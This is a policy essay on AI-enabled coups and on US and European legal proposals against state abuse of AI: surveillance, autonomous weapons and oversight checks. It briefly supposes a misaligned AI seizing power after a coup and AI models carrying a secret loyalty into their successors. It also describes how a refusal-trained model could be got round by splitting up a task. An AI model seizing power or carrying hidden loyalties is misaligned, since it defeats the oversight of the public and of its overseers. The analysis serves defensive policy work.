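This could happen in several ways. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI that follows the leader's orders. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into models that the army later buys, and those models could pass it on when they help build their successors. Or a small group could have a far better model than anyone else for some months and use it to plan, hack and persuade.

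Suppose a coup needs 100 commanders, and each has a 3% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is about 5%. If AI cuts the number of commanders needed to three, the chance rises to about 91%. These numbers are illustrative, and real refusals are not independent, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do. But drones that run the same model are much less independent than soldiers and will probably all obey or all refuse, which makes the model a common cause of failure.

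The threat is partly in the future, since no army could yet replace most of its soldiers with machines. But surveillance and administration need only software, and a leader with some loyal troops doesn't have to replace all the others.

A reply to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong warns that a misaligned AI used in a coup could also seize power for itself, because anyone attempting the coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI instead handed power to the person who gave the order, the reply notes, that would at least be evidence that alignment worked, but the country would still have suffered a coup.

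### Amodei's two absolute limits

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists four uses of AI that could entrench an autocracy: surveillance, propaganda, autonomous weapons and strategic planning. Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. This limit completely rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda directed at a country's own people.

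The essay's example of surveillance is a government that records what people say to each other on the street, which Amodei thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. Until recently this would have been pointless, because listening to 300 million people each speak for ten minutes a day would take more than six million officials working eight-hour shifts. AI could transcribe the recordings and infer who was loyal to the government. As an example of propaganda, Amodei imagines an AI agent that gets to know someone over several years and uses that knowledge to shape all of their opinions.

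Autonomous weapons and strategic planning are different because democracies may need them. Drones have been key to Ukraine's defence, and Amodei expects them to matter for Taiwan. His main fear is that a handful of people could direct a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He therefore proposes prohibitions for the first two uses and safeguards for these two, perhaps including oversight from outside the executive branch.

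The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Anthropic itself works with the Pentagon and Palantir. Amodei lists AI companies as another possible threat, though he admits that it is awkward for the head of one to say so. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. Such promises would have the same weakness as the companies' promises to pause training.

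### Four proposals for American law

In June 2026 Amodei proposed four changes to the law. None deals with propaganda, although the January essay condemned it as strongly as it condemned surveillance. This is a gap, because the First Amendment stops the government from censoring citizens but not from trying to persuade them.

The simplest proposal is to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, for both police and soldiers. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally keeps federal troops from enforcing the law, but the Insurrection Act lets the President make exceptions, and neither law covers local police. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. The Constitution limits police use of force whatever the weapon, but no federal statute specifically requires a person to make the decision when a police robot kills, as the ban would.

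The second proposal would close what Amodei calls the data broker loophole. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have read the ruling as covering records an agency demands, not records it buys. Apps pass location data to brokers, who sell it to anyone, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Homeland Security. The House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

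If Congress closed the loophole, an agency would need evidence about a particular person before it could get that person's records. It could still record conversations in the street, because it would be collecting that data itself. Amodei's June proposal therefore does not prevent the main example of abuse in the January essay. Preventing it would require limiting what agencies may do with data, however they obtained it.

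Amodei's third proposal is to make autonomous weapons accountable to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers. Soldiers must disobey clearly illegal orders, and a judge can jail an official who defies the court, but neither check works on a drone. Amodei suggests giving a legal review panel or the courts an off switch, training the weapons to recognise and respond to legitimate authority, or both.

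An off switch would be most useful in a slow operation, such as a President using drones to occupy a city for several weeks. But an enemy who forged a court order could ground the whole fleet, and a President might argue that judges have no right to disarm the commander-in-chief. Limiting the switch to operations inside the country would reduce both problems.

Finally, anyone facing adverse government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use against them. Criminal defendants already have a right to a lawyer, at public expense if they are poor. In most tax, immigration and benefits cases, people can bring a lawyer only if they pay. If the tax authority used a leading model to examine ten years of a café's accounts, the owner could use an equally good model to check the findings and write an appeal. The cost would probably be modest. But the right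 would not give the owner the government's data, and it would not help people who do not know that the government is acting against them.

### Bills and amendments in Congress

Congress has focused on the Pentagon's use of AI. In March, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) linked the first draft legislation to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June. Just Security (2026) describes these bills as one of the first serious congressional efforts to set safeguards for military AI.

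Some of the senators aimed to put their limits in the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill. The table compares three of the separate bills with the version of the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June.

| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Main exception or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Sen. Elissa Slotkin) | A person must authorise lethal force | No AI monitoring without a legal basis specific to the individual | The Defense Secretary can waive the weapons rule |
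| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand) | Most fully autonomous ones banned | Banned | Semi-autonomous, non-lethal and "defensive" systems |
| HALO Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | A human commander has the final say | Some uses banned | Other surveillance uses remain legal |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Human judgment, manual control and records required | Less specific than the other three | Fully autonomous weapons remain legal |

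All four would stop AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, at least in some cases. A summary from Sen. Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), says only the President, as commander-in-chief, should make that decision. Gillibrand would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

Slotkin's exception is the most worrying, because the Secretary whom the rule restrains would decide when to waive it. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the Secretary would have to sign the waiver personally and notify Congress within five days, but could put important details in a classified annex. A waiver would also require "extraordinary circumstances". In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, experts said such workarounds could weaken the bills or make them ineffective. Gillibrand's exception for defensive systems has a similar problem, because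 a government can describe almost any weapon as defensive.

The Senate committee's text had the best prospects, because the Republican majority accepted it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would require that an operator be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses. But the committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds.

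The House draft was less demanding, and ARI criticised it for not strengthening human control over autonomous weapons. The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. The June limits were therefore not yet law, and negotiators can change or drop a committee's provisions before the final vote. The separate bills, such as the one to ban superintelligence, will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it passes them.

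Some weaker rules are already in force. The 2026 defence act lets Congress see more of the Pentagon's legal analysis of autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare. It also requires each intelligence agency to evaluate the lawfulness and safety of its own AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the guidance the Biden White House issued in 2024.

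The Pentagon says it already complies. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*). If so, the bills would change very little for it. But it is unclear from Parnell's answer whether the Pentagon counts analyzing purchased data as surveillance.

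The greatest weakness of these bills is that they all bind only the Pentagon. An American government that wanted to watch its critics would be more likely to use the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or local police.

### The Council of Europe report

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from 46 national parliaments, has considered a broader set of measures. *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026), a report and draft resolution presented in June, covers surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. It discusses deepfakes, social media and foreign interference much more than the American bills do. It also recommends that governments use antitrust law to keep power from concentrating in a few technology companies.

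The draft words its most serious measures cautiously, asking governments to "consider" red lines and a moratorium on "super AI", and to reflect on whether they need to regulate AI for national security and defence. It also urges them to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the convention's exemption for national security would remain. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding.

One of its firmer suggestions, mandatory fact-checking on social media, could become a tool of propaganda. A government that chose the fact-checkers could use them to label its critics' posts false. Watermarks on AI-generated images carry less of this risk because they show how an image was made, not whether its message is true.

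### A state that polices itself

The state can fine an AI company that breaks a rule, but when an official breaks one on the President's orders, the people who should investigate may also work for the President. Democracies deal with this by dividing oversight among several bodies, and AI trained to refuse illegal orders could be another check.

| Check | What it can see | What it can stop | How a government could capture it |
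|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Cases that somebody brings | Almost anything, by order | Appoint friendly judges or ignore rulings |
| Legislatures | Secret records, if they insist | Programmes that need money or renewed powers | Rely on party loyalty or mislead them |
| Inspectors general | Their agency's files | Nothing directly, but they can report | Dismiss them or withhold files |
| Whistleblowers | Their own part of the work | Nothing directly, but they can alert others | Threaten them or employ fewer people |
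| Suppliers | Very little on secret networks | Future sales | Threaten their contracts or buy elsewhere |
| AI trained to refuse | Each request it receives | That request, immediately | Retrain it or divide up the task |

Courts are powerful but often learn of an abuse late or not at all. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to American surveillance of foreigners' communications because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their own messages. Techdirt (2026) criticises the current programme, known as Section 702, for the same problem. The FBI can read Americans' messages to foreign targets without a warrant, and those Americans have few ways of finding out.

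Legislators can ask about secret programmes, but officials may not answer truthfully. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful, and Congress voted to end it. These checks worked only after Snowden had broken the law to reveal the programme, which had already run for years.

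An expiry date on any new surveillance power would give a legislature a stronger check than the right to repeal it. Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to repeal a law over a President's veto, but either chamber can let a law expire by doing nothing. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House left for a recess in June 2026 without extending Section 702, which put the authority on course to lapse.

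Inspectors general can find abuses that outsiders would miss. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that three of the department's agencies had bought and used phone location data without following privacy rules. But the President can replace inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge ruled in September that this had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The Secretary of Defense can also block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, as long as Congress is told.

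AI makes whistleblowing a weaker check by reducing the number of people involved. If three analysts and a model do the work of 1,000 analysts, there are 997 fewer potential witnesses. Schiff's bill would protect whistleblowers, which should make each remaining witness more likely to speak, but that could hardly make up for losing so many.

A model trained to refuse illegal orders could replace some of the lost resistance, because it receives every order and does not depend on leaks. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments build such limits into AI used by the state. But the model would have to judge whether an order was illegal from the facts its operator gave it, and someone at the developer would have decided which orders it should refuse. An official with access to the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing.

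Congress could answer some of these objections by listing the orders that government AI must refuse, such as firing on peaceful protesters or arresting legislators to prevent a vote. Elected legislators would then write the list instead of a company. The law would also protect suppliers, since the D.C. Circuit has let the Pentagon exclude a company partly because its model refuses some tasks. Testers from outside the executive branch could check the model before deployment and keep a digital fingerprint of it to detect any later retraining.

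The six checks are much less independent than they appear in the table. All except the refusing model depend on somebody discovering the abuse, so secrecy can defeat five of them at once. A President whose party controls Congress can also weaken several of them together through appointments and dismissals. Adding another inspector would help less than requiring records that the agency cannot delete, with a copy held by the courts or Congress.

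### An agency profiles protesters

Suppose a branch of the Department of Homeland Security wants to know who is organising protests outside its offices. It buys a month of location data for 5,000 phones that were at the protests. The records contain no names, but a phone's overnight location is usually its owner's home. An AI model matches the addresses with property and voter records, reads the owners' public posts, and ranks all 5,000 people by how likely they are to be organisers. If the matching is wrong 2% of the time, about 100 phones are matched to the wrong person.

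The agency needs no warrant under the government's reading of *Carpenter*, because it bought the data. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it exempts authorised law enforcement. The agency would claim that exemption by saying it was investigating threats to federal buildings.

Closing the data broker loophole would change the result because the government would need a warrant. A judge might grant one for two people who threw petrol bombs, but not for thousands who carried signs. The bills on military AI would not apply, because Homeland Security is not part of the Pentagon. If military intelligence bought the same data, Slotkin's bill would forbid the ranking unless the analysts had a legal basis for each person.

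Whether anyone found out about the file would probably depend on the three or four people running the project, or on an inspector general who noticed the broker's invoice. A protester who learned of the file could then sue, and a court could order the agency to delete it. The right to equally capable AI would help the protester with the lawsuit but not with discovering the file. The model might refuse to rank people by their politics, but the agency could ask it only to match phones with addresses, then use a spreadsheet to count how many protests each person had attended.

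The rule against buying the data is the most dependable protection in this case, because it applies before anyone has built a profile and because a purchase leaves a contract and a payment that an auditor can trace. Once the agency has the data, every later safeguard depends on knowing what officials do with it in private.

### Emergencies, rivals and vague terms

Critics of strict limits can point to emergencies, such as a bomber loose in a city, when police may need location records within minutes. American law already allows searches without a warrant when there is no time to get one. Congress could apply the same exception to purchased data, with a judge reviewing the search within a day or two. But emergencies are also the usual pretext for seizing power. Yoon, for example, justified martial law as a defence against sympathisers of North Korea. An exception should therefore lapse quickly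 unless another branch of government renews it. Slotkin's waiver would be safer if it ended after, for example, 72 hours unless Congress voted to extend it or a court approved it.

Another objection is that China will not limit itself. This is a good reason to allow autonomous weapons abroad, as Amodei does, but a weak reason to allow them at home. Profiling American protesters does not help the United States win a war over Taiwan. Defence against foreign attacks on American soil is a harder case. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. A ban on all domestic use would forbid the army from using such a weapon at a base in Texas. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would allow it, but would need a rule for aircraft with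 people on board.

The word "mass" is a problem because there is no agreed number of people it covers. If Congress set the threshold at 10,000, an agency could avoid it by profiling 9,999 people at a time in separate projects. Slotkin's approach is better because it depends on whether the government has a legal reason to monitor each individual, so it needs no number. Without such a reason, an agency could not profile 50 journalists or 50 million voters. Agencies would object that they sometimes have to search many records to find one unknown suspect. A law could allow this if a judge approved the search and the agency deleted everyone else's data.

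"Fully autonomous" is harder to define. An officer who approves 300 targets an hour has 12 seconds for each, and may do little more than press a button. A law that requires only a human decision would permit this. The Senate committee's text requires records that would at least let an investigator see how quickly the officer approved each target and whether the officer rejected any.
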